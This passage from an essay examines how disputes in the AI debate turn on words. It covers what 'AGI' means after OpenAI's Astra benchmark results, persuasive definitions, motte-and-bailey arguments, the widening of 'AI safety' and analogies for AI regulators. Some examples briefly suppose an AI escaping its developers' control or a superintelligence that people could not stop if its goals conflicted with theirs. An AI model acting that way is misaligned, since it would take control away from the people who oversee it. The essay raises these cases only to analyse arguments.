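But the two are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. Other figures copied on launch day are also worth checking, because *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI changed several of Astra's benchmark results after publishing them.

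The parties also agree about much of what Astra can do. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. In his first reaction, which the forum user gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus accepted that Astra looks "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggest a genuine advance.

A factual dispute remains about how far these abilities extend. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Before Astra came out, Marcus complained in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Without the banned word, the question is whether a system that masters unfamiliar games can also handle unfamiliar work, with incomplete instructions and no clear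 sign of success, about as reliably as a competent adult. Researchers could find out by having independent employers choose a wide range of tasks and counting the system's failures. Brockman has not said publicly how he expects such a trial to go, so he and Marcus may disagree about less than they seem to.

They may still disagree about how to use the word. Several definitions are available.

| Source of the definition | What AGI requires | How Astra compares |
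|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Benchmark scores do not settle it |
| ARC Prize | The ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Shown only for small games |
| Marcus and Miles Brundage's list | Ten demanding achievements | Meets one or two, on Marcus's estimate |
| Huang's post | Not stated | Nobody can tell |

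Marcus's estimate comes from Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. He drew up his list of tasks for a bet with Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Forrester's report accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts, since Marcus had also helped to develop a different definition and several items on his list look more like superintelligence. The complaint about the standard is reasonable, because the list includes writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries, which hardly any humans can do. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on the list long before Astra existed, so Marcus did not invent it to exclude this model.

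All these people could agree about how Astra does on each definition and still disagree about which definition should count as AGI. Marcus objected to who was deciding, calling Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI. The foundation had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

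The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is "general". If he is right, better tests alone will not end the argument, because someone will always have to decide which abilities count and how much each matters.

### The definition in Microsoft's contracts

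Until recently, the meaning of AGI also had financial consequences, because OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early investor, made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel of experts had to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI had to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, in a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

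The companies replaced those terms on 27 April. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will now share revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* lists the same terms. Willison infers that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. The full contract is private, but the definition of AGI matters little if payments run to a fixed year regardless of technological progress.

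If OpenAI had formally declared in March that it had achieved AGI, its lawyers and Microsoft's would have had strong reasons to argue about what the term meant. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, no publicly known payment between the two companies depended on whether he was right. His remark therefore can't be explained as an attempt to stop paying Microsoft, though he still had an interest in selling OpenAI's product.

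### How definitions move forecasts

People who publish forecasts for "AGI" may be giving dates for different events. The best evidence that this matters is a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues for the research group AI Impacts. They asked some researchers, chosen at random, about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

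The surveyed researchers expected full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. In the previous year's survey, the gap was 104 years, with high-level machine intelligence forecast for 2060 and full automation for 2164. Yet an occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them in every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so different priors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

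The questions differed in more than their definitions. The researchers who forecast full automation first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have made them think of obstacles, and only the other group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap between the forecasts therefore reflects these differences as well as the definitions. Even so, a journalist who reports from this survey that AI researchers expect machines to overtake human workers by 2047 could instead have reported 2116.

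Forecasts from different organisations are harder to compare. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute used its own definition when it surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters in spring 2026.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One "weakly general" system passes a conversation test, does well on school-level mathematics and language puzzles, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
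| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a harder conversation test, academic and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| The institute's experts | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The 18 years between 2032 and 2050 may reflect differences between the respondents as well as the institute's demanding definition, since people who choose to forecast AI on a website may expect faster progress than an invited panel. The two Metaculus questions are a better comparison, because they drew similar numbers of people from the same site, about 1,800 and 1,900, and the forecasts were still four years apart. The institute's definition is also easier to meet in one respect, because it leaves out mainly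 physical work, while Metaculus's second question requires a machine that can put a car kit together.

The institute's dates are also conditional, which headlines can easily omit. The median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent only later. This estimate is approximate because the 80 per cent and the 2050 date are medians that may come from different panellists. Because the forecast is about whether a panel will *agree* that AGI exists, it is partly a forecast of how experts will use the word.

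### Where the test runs out

Chalmers gives "ought" and "conscious" as examples of words that are hard to replace. Two people who disagree about whether a mouse is conscious can stop using the word and discuss whether it has experiences, but that is the same question. Once they have ruled out every such term, they may be unable to state their disagreement, even though it is real. Chalmers calls disputes like this bedrock disputes. Coxon's complaint that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives may lead to one, because it rests on what people ought to do. The word "AGI" is much less likely to lead to one, since people can describe what a system does without it.

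A dispute can also be partly verbal, like the one over Astra. Someone who notices the verbal part may dismiss the rest as "just semantics" and miss the question of how Astra handles unfamiliar work. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because it accuses careful people of arguing about nothing. People who post about AI are usually less careful than philosophers, but they deserve at least a chance to restate their claim before someone calls the dispute merely verbal.

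The test works only if the speakers say what they meant. An outsider can list what Huang might have meant by AGI, but only Huang can say which he meant. The test also requires each person to keep to one meaning throughout the argument, and some speakers have good reasons not to.

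## Redefining terms as a tactic

Some arguments persuade only because a key word changes meaning partway through. People in the AI debate often accuse their opponents of arguing this way, but the accusation covers several different tactics, and some of the people accused are honestly revising how they use a word.

### Four moves

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described persuasive definitions, which give a word new content while keeping its approving or disapproving force, in the journal *Mind* in 1938. In his example, which CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* reproduces, two people discuss a friend. One says the friend lacks culture, pointing to his education and conversation. The other keeps the praise in "culture" but changes what the word refers to, answering that the friend has far deeper culture than most people because he is imaginative, sensitive and original.

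Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave a broad definition of AI safety in *Science* in 2023. She wrote that making advanced AI safe also means reducing the risks to human rights, social justice and democracy (quoted in Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*). Nearly everyone wants AI to be safe, so readers who accept this definition will probably support these aims too. The aims may deserve support, but the definition alone is no reason to support them. Readers can check whether the word is influencing them by replacing it with its new definition and asking whether they still approve. "True" or "real" before a disputed word is a common warning sign that it is being redefined.

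In a motte-and-bailey, a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) after a kind of medieval castle, whose inhabitants worked the pleasant land of the bailey and ran to a stone tower, the motte, when attacked. Scott Alexander popularised the idea in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), using the claim that reality is socially constructed as an example. That claim can mean that culture affects how people divide up colours, which is plainly true, or that no culture's account of the world is truer than another's, which is much less plain.

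Suppose someone says that an AI system will escape its makers' control and kill everyone within ten years. When challenged, he defends only the claim that developers will one day lose control of a powerful system, and next week he repeats the original. A listener gives the bold claim $B$ a probability of 20 per cent and the modest claim $M$ 80 per cent. The bold claim can be true only if the modest one is, so even a complete proof of the modest claim would raise the bold one very little:

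$$P(B\mid M)=\frac{P(B)}{P(M)}=\frac{0.20}{0.80}=0.25$$

A speaker can make a bold claim and then defend only a modest one that uses the same words. If listeners lose track of which claim he defended, they may give the bold claim credit that only the modest one earned. Sceptics of AI risk can do this by announcing that language models are harmless because they only predict text, and then defending only the claim that developers train them to predict text. Asking "Which of these are you claiming?" and writing down the answer usually exposes the switch.

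Shackel wrote that this diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a philosophical doctrine, though *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016) points out that parts of his account are unclear, which complicates the claim. The diagnosis does show that defending the modest claim does not establish the bold one. The bold claim may still be true, and someone else may have a good argument for it.

In 2012, Alexander described the noncentral fallacy and called it the worst argument in the world. The speaker puts something in a category that people feel strongly about because of its typical members, then asks them to feel the same way about this atypical one. *The Central Fallacy* gives the example of the word "criminal", which brings Al Capone to mind. Martin Luther King was also a criminal, because he broke laws in protest, but the reasons for despising Capone do not apply to him. In the AI debate, critics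 call a joint slowdown a "cartel", and artists call training on their work "theft", although a typical thief leaves the owner without the thing he took.

A reader can check by asking why people dislike the typical case and whether that reason carries over, as it sometimes does. *Defending the non central fallacy* warns that a critic who matches an argument to the pattern must also show that the argument stops being convincing once someone spells it out. People dislike cartels because rivals who agree to sell less can charge more. AI companies that agreed to release models more slowly might also be able to charge more for their existing models, so the "cartel" accusation keeps some of its force.

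A loaded label contains a judgement that its user has not argued for. In 1824, Jeremy Bentham listed such labels, which he called "question-begging appellatives", among the fallacies of politicians. The usual example in this debate is "doomer", which appeared in the title of an August episode of *All-In*, the podcast David Sacks co-hosts. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) summarises the episode. Calling someone a doomer treats a belief about probabilities as a gloomy temperament, so the speaker can avoid discussing the probabilities. Some people who want faster AI development call themselves "accelerationists", but applying that label to anyone who opposes a particular rule suggests that they want speed whatever the consequences. A listener can replace either label with a claim, such as "thinks extinction is more than 10 per cent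 likely" or "opposes compulsory testing", and see how much of the criticism remains.

### Honest changes of meaning

People often have good reasons to change what a word means. When astronomers settled their argument about Pluto in 2006, they voted on the new definition in public, applied it to every body orbiting the sun, and corrected the number of planets from nine to eight. They did not go back to counting nine when it suited them. Their case suggests four questions to ask about any change of meaning:

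1. Has the speaker announced it?
2. Does the speaker apply the new meaning to their own claims, including where it is inconvenient?
3. Do conclusions that people reached under the old meaning still hold under the new one, and has the speaker checked?
4. Does the speaker switch back?

None of these questions is about the speaker's intent, which is very hard to establish. Shackel later wrote on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that convicting people of intellectual wrongs is difficult, because there are indefinitely many ways to cheat and most have no simple description. Stevenson allowed that people use persuasive definitions "consciously or unconsciously". Someone who moves between two senses of a word may not have noticed that there are two, especially if both support a conclusion they like. An observer would see no difference between that person and a deliberate equivocator, much as a motivated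 listener can look the same as one with a different prior.

The questions still work because they concern public statements, which anyone can check. If a speaker proves a modest claim and then concludes a bold one, the argument is invalid whether they did it deliberately or by mistake. In either case, the remedy is to ask the speaker to choose one meaning and keep to it. The speaker can agree to that without admitting to anything, so the request is more likely to succeed than an accusation of dishonesty.

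Hardly anyone announces a small change of meaning in conversation, so failing to announce one proves little. Switching back to the old definition whenever it helps is much stronger evidence of a problem, because someone who had honestly revised the definition would have no reason to do that.

### Who widened "AI safety"?

Albergotti reports that for most of the decade before 2024, "AI safety" was an informal term used by a small group of people worried about catastrophe. People who studied biased algorithms or surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields. By March 2024, the term also covered which ethnicities an image generator should depict, which was in the news because Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as Black. The new US AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

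Yudkowsky objected that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects that need separate names, since people usually think better about such problems separately. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on existential risk, also asked people to name the specific harm they meant, such as deepfakes. Others feared that conservatives would come to equate "AI safety" with "woke AI", and that this would hurt work on bioweapons risks.

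Yudkowsky also said that most people in the field of AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk. He guessed that they were broadening every term for work to prevent extinction in order to kill that work. Mike Solana, an executive at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the confusion over terms "purposeful" and said it benefited people obsessed with diversity. Neither offered evidence of a plan in the remarks Albergotti reports.

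Nelson replied that academic researchers and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had always used a broad definition, and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023, when it set up an institute for the technical risks of future systems. By contrast, she said, the US vice president gave a speech that same weekend about fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.

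Both histories can be true, because each describes the speaker's own colleagues. The two groups had used the word in different senses for years without much trouble. Once ChatGPT made AI a public concern, they began competing for the same institutes, budgets and officials, and it started to matter which sense an official had in mind.

The answers to the first two questions favor Nelson. She published her broad definition before either government had announced its institute, and it includes catastrophic risks, so she wasn't trying to define Yudkowsky's work out of the field. The third question is harder for both sides. If a legislature funds an institute because researchers have warned of extinction, those warnings don't justify spending the money on workforce skills. But if a poll finds that the public wants "AI safety", many respondents may be thinking of fraud and deepfakes, and a campaigner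 against extinction can't claim them all as supporters. On this evidence, two communities used the same term for different things, and nobody has shown that either took it from the other. Yudkowsky's advice to use two names is good whether or not his guess about motives is right.

In 2025 the British and US governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Announcing the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as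 a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

When a government changes an institution's name along with its remit, the change is hard to miss. The name "AI Security Institute" gives readers no reason to expect a chapter on fair loans in its reports, but the old name left that unclear. The British announcement easily satisfies the first question because it also listed what the institute would stop doing. Lutnick's wording was more loaded. Someone who wants tests for discrimination may not be asking for censorship at all, and "innovation" in a testing body's name encourages people to approve of it, just as "safety" did.

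The people who wanted "AI safety" to refer only to catastrophic risks did not get their way, but the institutes' remits moved somewhat towards the one they preferred. The fear that "safety" would become a political liability also looks reasonable in hindsight, at least in Washington. The renaming alone does not show that the term's wider meaning caused this, since a new administration that wanted to please the AI industry might have disliked any safety institute.

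### An FAA, a FINRA or a DMV

In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed.

A month later Demis Hassabis proposed a different approach, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggested a federally overseen partnership or "self-regulatory organisation" funded mostly by industry. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

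In August, Sacks objected to calling the FINRA plan a self-regulatory organization (SRO). "It's not an SRO because it's not self-regulating," he said, in remarks reproduced by the partisan site Freedom Bunker. He called the "self" a fig leaf for a new agency that would report to the government and approve models before release. He instead called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he also called it a Trojan horse because voluntary standards could later become compulsory.

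The word "self-regulatory" suggests something milder than what Hassabis described, and it might mislead a reader who got no further. But Hassabis openly set out the compulsory stage in the same essay as the voluntary one, and he mentioned that the body could coordinate a slowdown.

FINRA is hard to classify. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) describes it as industry-funded and self-regulatory under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) notes that it is not technically part of the government, but a photo caption in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) calls it a US agency. If no body that answers to the government counts as self-regulating, then FINRA doesn't either, and Sacks's complaint applies to the financial industry's vocabulary as much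 as to Hassabis. Sacks has a better point about what the body would do, because FINRA mainly licenses and disciplines brokers, while a body that had to approve each product before its release would have a job more like the FAA's.

Sacks fears that the government would have too much control over a self-regulatory body for AI, while critics on the left, such as Steele, fear that the industry would. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

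The proposals are easier to compare when people drop all the analogies and ask who tests a model and who can stop it. They include Anthropic's leaked draft bill, as Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes it, and a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | A government agency or private bodies it authorises | The government, for unacceptable risk in four areas |
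| Hassabis, July 2026 | A body funded mostly by industry, under federal oversight | The body, once passing becomes compulsory |
| Treasury plan, July 2026 | An independent regulator reporting to the SEC | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department | Federal judges in Washington, at the department's request |

The leading companies disagree less than their analogies suggest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman all want outside testing of frontier models before release and a body that can restrict the dangerous ones. The choice of analogy mainly affects how the public will feel, because people associate the FAA with safe air travel and the DMV with long waits.

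Sacks's argument for his label is that models would wait in line while Chinese developers pulled ahead. Whether they would wait depends on how many testers there are. A team that needs 30 days per model can test about 12 a year, so if companies submit 20, the queue grows by 8 every year. Two such teams could test 24, and no lasting queue would form. Sacks also said that the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) take years to approve new products. That would be a strong objection to copying their procedures, but Hassabis proposed 30 days.

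Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that most people support licensing drivers, however much they hate the queue. He accepts the comparison but points to a different part of it. The same method can check whether Sacks would apply his standard to himself. If a compulsory test is a "DMV for AI", then releasing models without one is "unlicensed driving for AI", a label Sacks would presumably find unfair.

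Comparing Anthropic's draft bill to the FAA makes the bill sound stricter than it is. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified it, whereas the draft would allow an AI model unless a judge blocks it. Anthropic defended the bill as the framework it had advocated since June. It could add that Amodei's essay limited the blocking power to four kinds of risk and asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, which a court provides. Even so, the text would surprise someone who supported the plan because it sounded like aviation regulation.

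The administration's allies have also used analogies loosely. In May the press reported that the White House was considering an "FDA for AI". On *All-In*, the investor Brad Gerstner cited the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett as saying that the phrase had meant coordination, not approval in advance, according to Shortform's *Elon's Anthropic Deal, The Next AI Monopoly, FDA for AI Panic* (2026). In August Sacks used the same phrase in its harsh sense to describe what Amodei had "always wanted". Neither man contradicted himself, but the podcast's listeners heard the phrase used mildly for a friend's plan and harshly for an opponent's.

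According to Kahn, Amodei responded to the wider dispute by saying that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". That is the right test, and it should apply to his own draft bill too. Writers can also avoid the problem by naming the policy they want. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) do this in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, where they ask Congress for a new expert agency. Readers who dislike government agencies will know at once that they disagree. But the paper also uses the phrase "regulatory debt", which makes leaving old gaps in the law sound like owing money.

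### When no single person switches

The Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. Its signatories, who ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is strong public support for it.

Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House after helping to write its AI plan, thought the signatures would end up supporting something else. He called the Statement "a prelude" to demanding that global institutions hold a monopoly over the technology, according to *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, an essay on the Rationalist forum LessWrong. He wrote that there was no consensus on that, so it was counterproductive to create a false appearance of one in favour of a "radical and dangerous policy objective".

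Ball's worry is reasonable. People remember petitions for their famous names rather than their wording, and an official who sees a long list of signatures may assume the signers share a programme. A ban also needs someone to enforce it, so he can fairly ask the organisers what they have in mind. The LessWrong essay's author, who thinks humanity is in peril and wants drastic political change, also considers the concern legitimate.

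The signatories can reply that they signed what they meant. A broad coalition can honestly agree on a minimum. A petition for a speed limit outside a school may include a few signatories who would like to ban cars, but that doesn't make the others dishonest. Hinton and Bannon agree on so little else that nobody could reasonably infer a shared plan for world government. The Statement is also a strange choice for a motte, since a ban on superintelligence is already a bold demand that many people reject.

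A ban would not require the monopoly Ball describes, either. More than 180 countries have joined a treaty that bans biological weapons, and no global institution has the exclusive right to make them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, so Ball could object that it is a poor model. That would be a good argument for including inspectors in a ban on superintelligence, but inspectors who check that nobody is building it are different from an institution with the exclusive right to build it.

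Later proposals did go further than the Statement, which allows for the ban to end. By December 2026, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. However, the bill would be a national law, not a global monopoly, and it does not show what thousands of other people wanted when they signed the Statement.

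This is a hard case for the four questions, because everyone involved might pass them. Suppose Hinton signs the Statement and never asks for more, while an activist openly campaigns for a global monopoly and never pretends to want less. Neither has changed the meaning of anything or switched back, but the public may come to believe that Hinton supports the monopoly. The LessWrong essay calls this a multi-stage motte-and-bailey, and quotes an account of "hedge drift", in which the originator of a claim qualifies it carefully and other people drop the qualifications as they repeat it. The originator can still defend the qualified claim (the motte) while others spread the unqualified one (the bailey), which the originator may or may not have wanted.

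The third question still works if listeners apply it to the evidence instead of the speaker. The signatures are evidence only of support for a conditional ban. An activist who writes "Hinton and Prince Harry agree that one world body must control AI" may sincerely support a global monopoly, but he has misstated what the signatories agreed to, and anyone can point that out.

Organisers have some responsibility as well. The account of hedge drift argues that people who expect others to drop their qualifications, and could easily prevent it, should try to. A listener can check whether organisers correct supporters who overstate what the signatories agreed to. Organisers can also say openly what further policies they favour. The LessWrong essay credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with doing this fairly consistently, since its staff admit they would risk war to stop illegal data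 centres, and complains that other groups have not always been so frank. It asks campaigners to guard against the drift and asks their critics for some slack, "but, like, not infinite slack". Its author admits to having no real solution.

Opponents of regulation can run into the same problem. A start-up founder may sign a letter asking for one national AI law in place of fifty state laws, alongside investors who want no law at all. The founder is not equivocating, and neither are the investors if they are open about their aim. But a lobbyist who shows a senator the letter as proof that start-ups oppose regulation is misusing the founder's signature, just as Ball feared someone would misuse Hinton's.

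## Restating another's view to check for misreading

The senator in that example could use the restatement test. She would call the founder, put his view in her own words, perhaps "You want one national AI law, and you would rather keep fifty state laws than have none", and ask him whether that is right. If he says no, she has caught a misreading before it could affect her vote. Several better-known methods resemble this test but detect different things.

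### What each method detects

Carl Rogers, an American psychotherapist, recommended the restatement test for arguments in 1951. In his version, nobody may make a point until they have restated what the previous speaker thinks and feels to that speaker's satisfaction. The speaker, rather than the audience, judges the restatement because the aim is to establish what the speaker meant. A listener can pass the test by repeating the speaker's phrases without understanding them, so it helps to add a prediction. Someone who thinks she understands Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" could predict what he would think of a six-week delay in training, and then ask him.

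Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, proposed in his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates* that each side, after restating the opponent's view, also say under what conditions it would be true. LeCun's comparison of AI with turbojets, for instance, is sound for any failure that engineers survive and learn from. Yampolskiy could accept this without changing his position, since he disputes only whether people would survive a failure of superintelligence.

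The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned Rapoport's advice into four rules in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013):

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

Thanking an opponent for a lesson mostly improves the tone. Listing points of agreement can be more useful, because it shows how much is in dispute.

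The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011, after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals understood conservatives better than conservatives understood liberals. Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Caplan offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. The test detects whether someone can reason from a view, because the impostor has to answer questions he did not prepare for. But it measures how well he understands a typical believer, not any particular one. It also rewards familiarity with jargon. A sceptic who has picked up the Rationalists' slang may fool the judges, while one who understands their arguments perfectly may be caught because he doesn't write like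 them.

Steelmanning means building the strongest version of an opposing view and answering that. It can expose weaknesses in one's own position, but it cannot detect a misreading and may hide one. Suppose a critic says that Amodei invented the danger to sell shares. A generous opponent might steelman this as the claim that Amodei's interests make his word weaker evidence. That claim is true, but the critic accused Amodei of lying. If the opponent answers only the improved claim, he leaves the accusation unanswered, and the critic can reasonably complain that nobody has listened to him.

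Rob Bensinger, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that steelmanning is useful only in special cases, and that people should normally aim to pass their opponent's ideological Turing test instead. Dennett's first rule can blur the two, since a restatement that makes its target wish he had put it that way may well have improved the view. A writer can avoid this problem by keeping two versions, one labelled as what the opponent said and the other as a claim the writer finds stronger. The opponent can then say whether he accepts the stronger one.

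The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux. Two people each look for their own cruxes, the beliefs that would change their minds if they turned out to be wrong, and then for a crux they share. Suppose Ana wants compulsory outside testing of new AI models because she thinks outsiders would find dangerous abilities that the developers miss. Ben opposes it because he thinks outsiders would find nothing new and would only cause delay. Whether outsiders find things that developers miss is a double crux. If they do, Ben should change his mind, and if they don't, Ana should, so they can stop arguing about testing and read the testers' past reports. The method can show where a disagreement lies, but the two people may find no double crux, or only cruxes that would close little of the gap, as in the adversarial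 collaboration on AI risk.

### Scoring an ideological Turing test

An ideological Turing test needs a pass mark. In a simple format, each judge sincerely holds the view in question and reads two short unsigned texts, one by someone else who holds it and one by an impostor, then picks the impostor. If the impostor is perfect, judges can only guess, and about half will be right. A reasonable rule is that the impostor passes if no more than 60 per cent of the judges pick correctly, but a small panel makes passing too easy.

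With $n$ judges, each of whom has a probability $q$ of spotting the impostor, and at most $c$ correct picks allowed, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{n-k}$$

The table compares a perfect impostor, for whom $q$ is 0.5, with a clumsy one, for whom it is 0.75.

| Judges | Correct picks allowed | Perfect impostor passes | Clumsy impostor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
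| 5 | 3 | 81 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 10 | 6 | 83 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 20 | 12 | 87 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 30 | 18 | 90 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 40 | 24 | 92 per cent | 3 per cent |

Five judges are enough to expose an impostor, because all five would guess right by luck only once in 32 tests. But five are too few to make a pass reliable, since a clumsy impostor would get past them more than a third of the time. A pass starts to be informative at about 30 judges. Catching a better impostor, whom each judge has a 65 per cent chance of spotting, takes roughly 115 judges and a slightly lower pass mark.

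The judges also have to work independently, and each should read a different pair of texts if possible. If forty people judge the same pair, their judgments are evidence about only one essay, and may show only that the sincere author wrote badly.

### Pinker and "perfect omniscience"

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. The podcaster Liron Shapira gave the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000 in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". Instead, he set out his objections to talk of an AI apocalypse, and Alexander replied with his own letter.

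One of Pinker's objections, which Alexander quotes in full, is that doomer scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power. He says his opponents extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally superintelligence, "the latter consisting of perfect omniscience". He answers that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

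His opponents would almost certainly reject the word "omniscience". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularized the term "superintelligence", used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, describes systems that easily outthink people on many kinds of tasks. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned of AI "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", but even he did not say it would know everything. Alexander writes that his argument requires only that each GPT model be more intelligent than the last and that one of them eventually pass humans. He adds that progress will no doubt level off at some point.

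Pinker had some basis for the idea, though. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. That is still reasoning from observation, but from so little that "omniscience" is a pardonable exaggeration of Yudkowsky's claim, although it is a poor description of what Alexander thinks.

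Alexander could probably accept this restatement: "Superintelligence would be AI that outperforms the most capable people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, including science, planning and persuasion. It would make mistakes and need data and experiments. The danger is that it could be so far ahead of people that they could not stop it if its goals conflicted with theirs." He would have to confirm it, but it avoids the claim he would be most likely to disown.

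Against this version, the objection that nothing can be omniscient has no target. The point about experiments is still relevant, because experiments take time however clever the scientist is. If thinking makes up a share $p$ of the work on a project, waiting for results makes up the rest, and AI does the thinking $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

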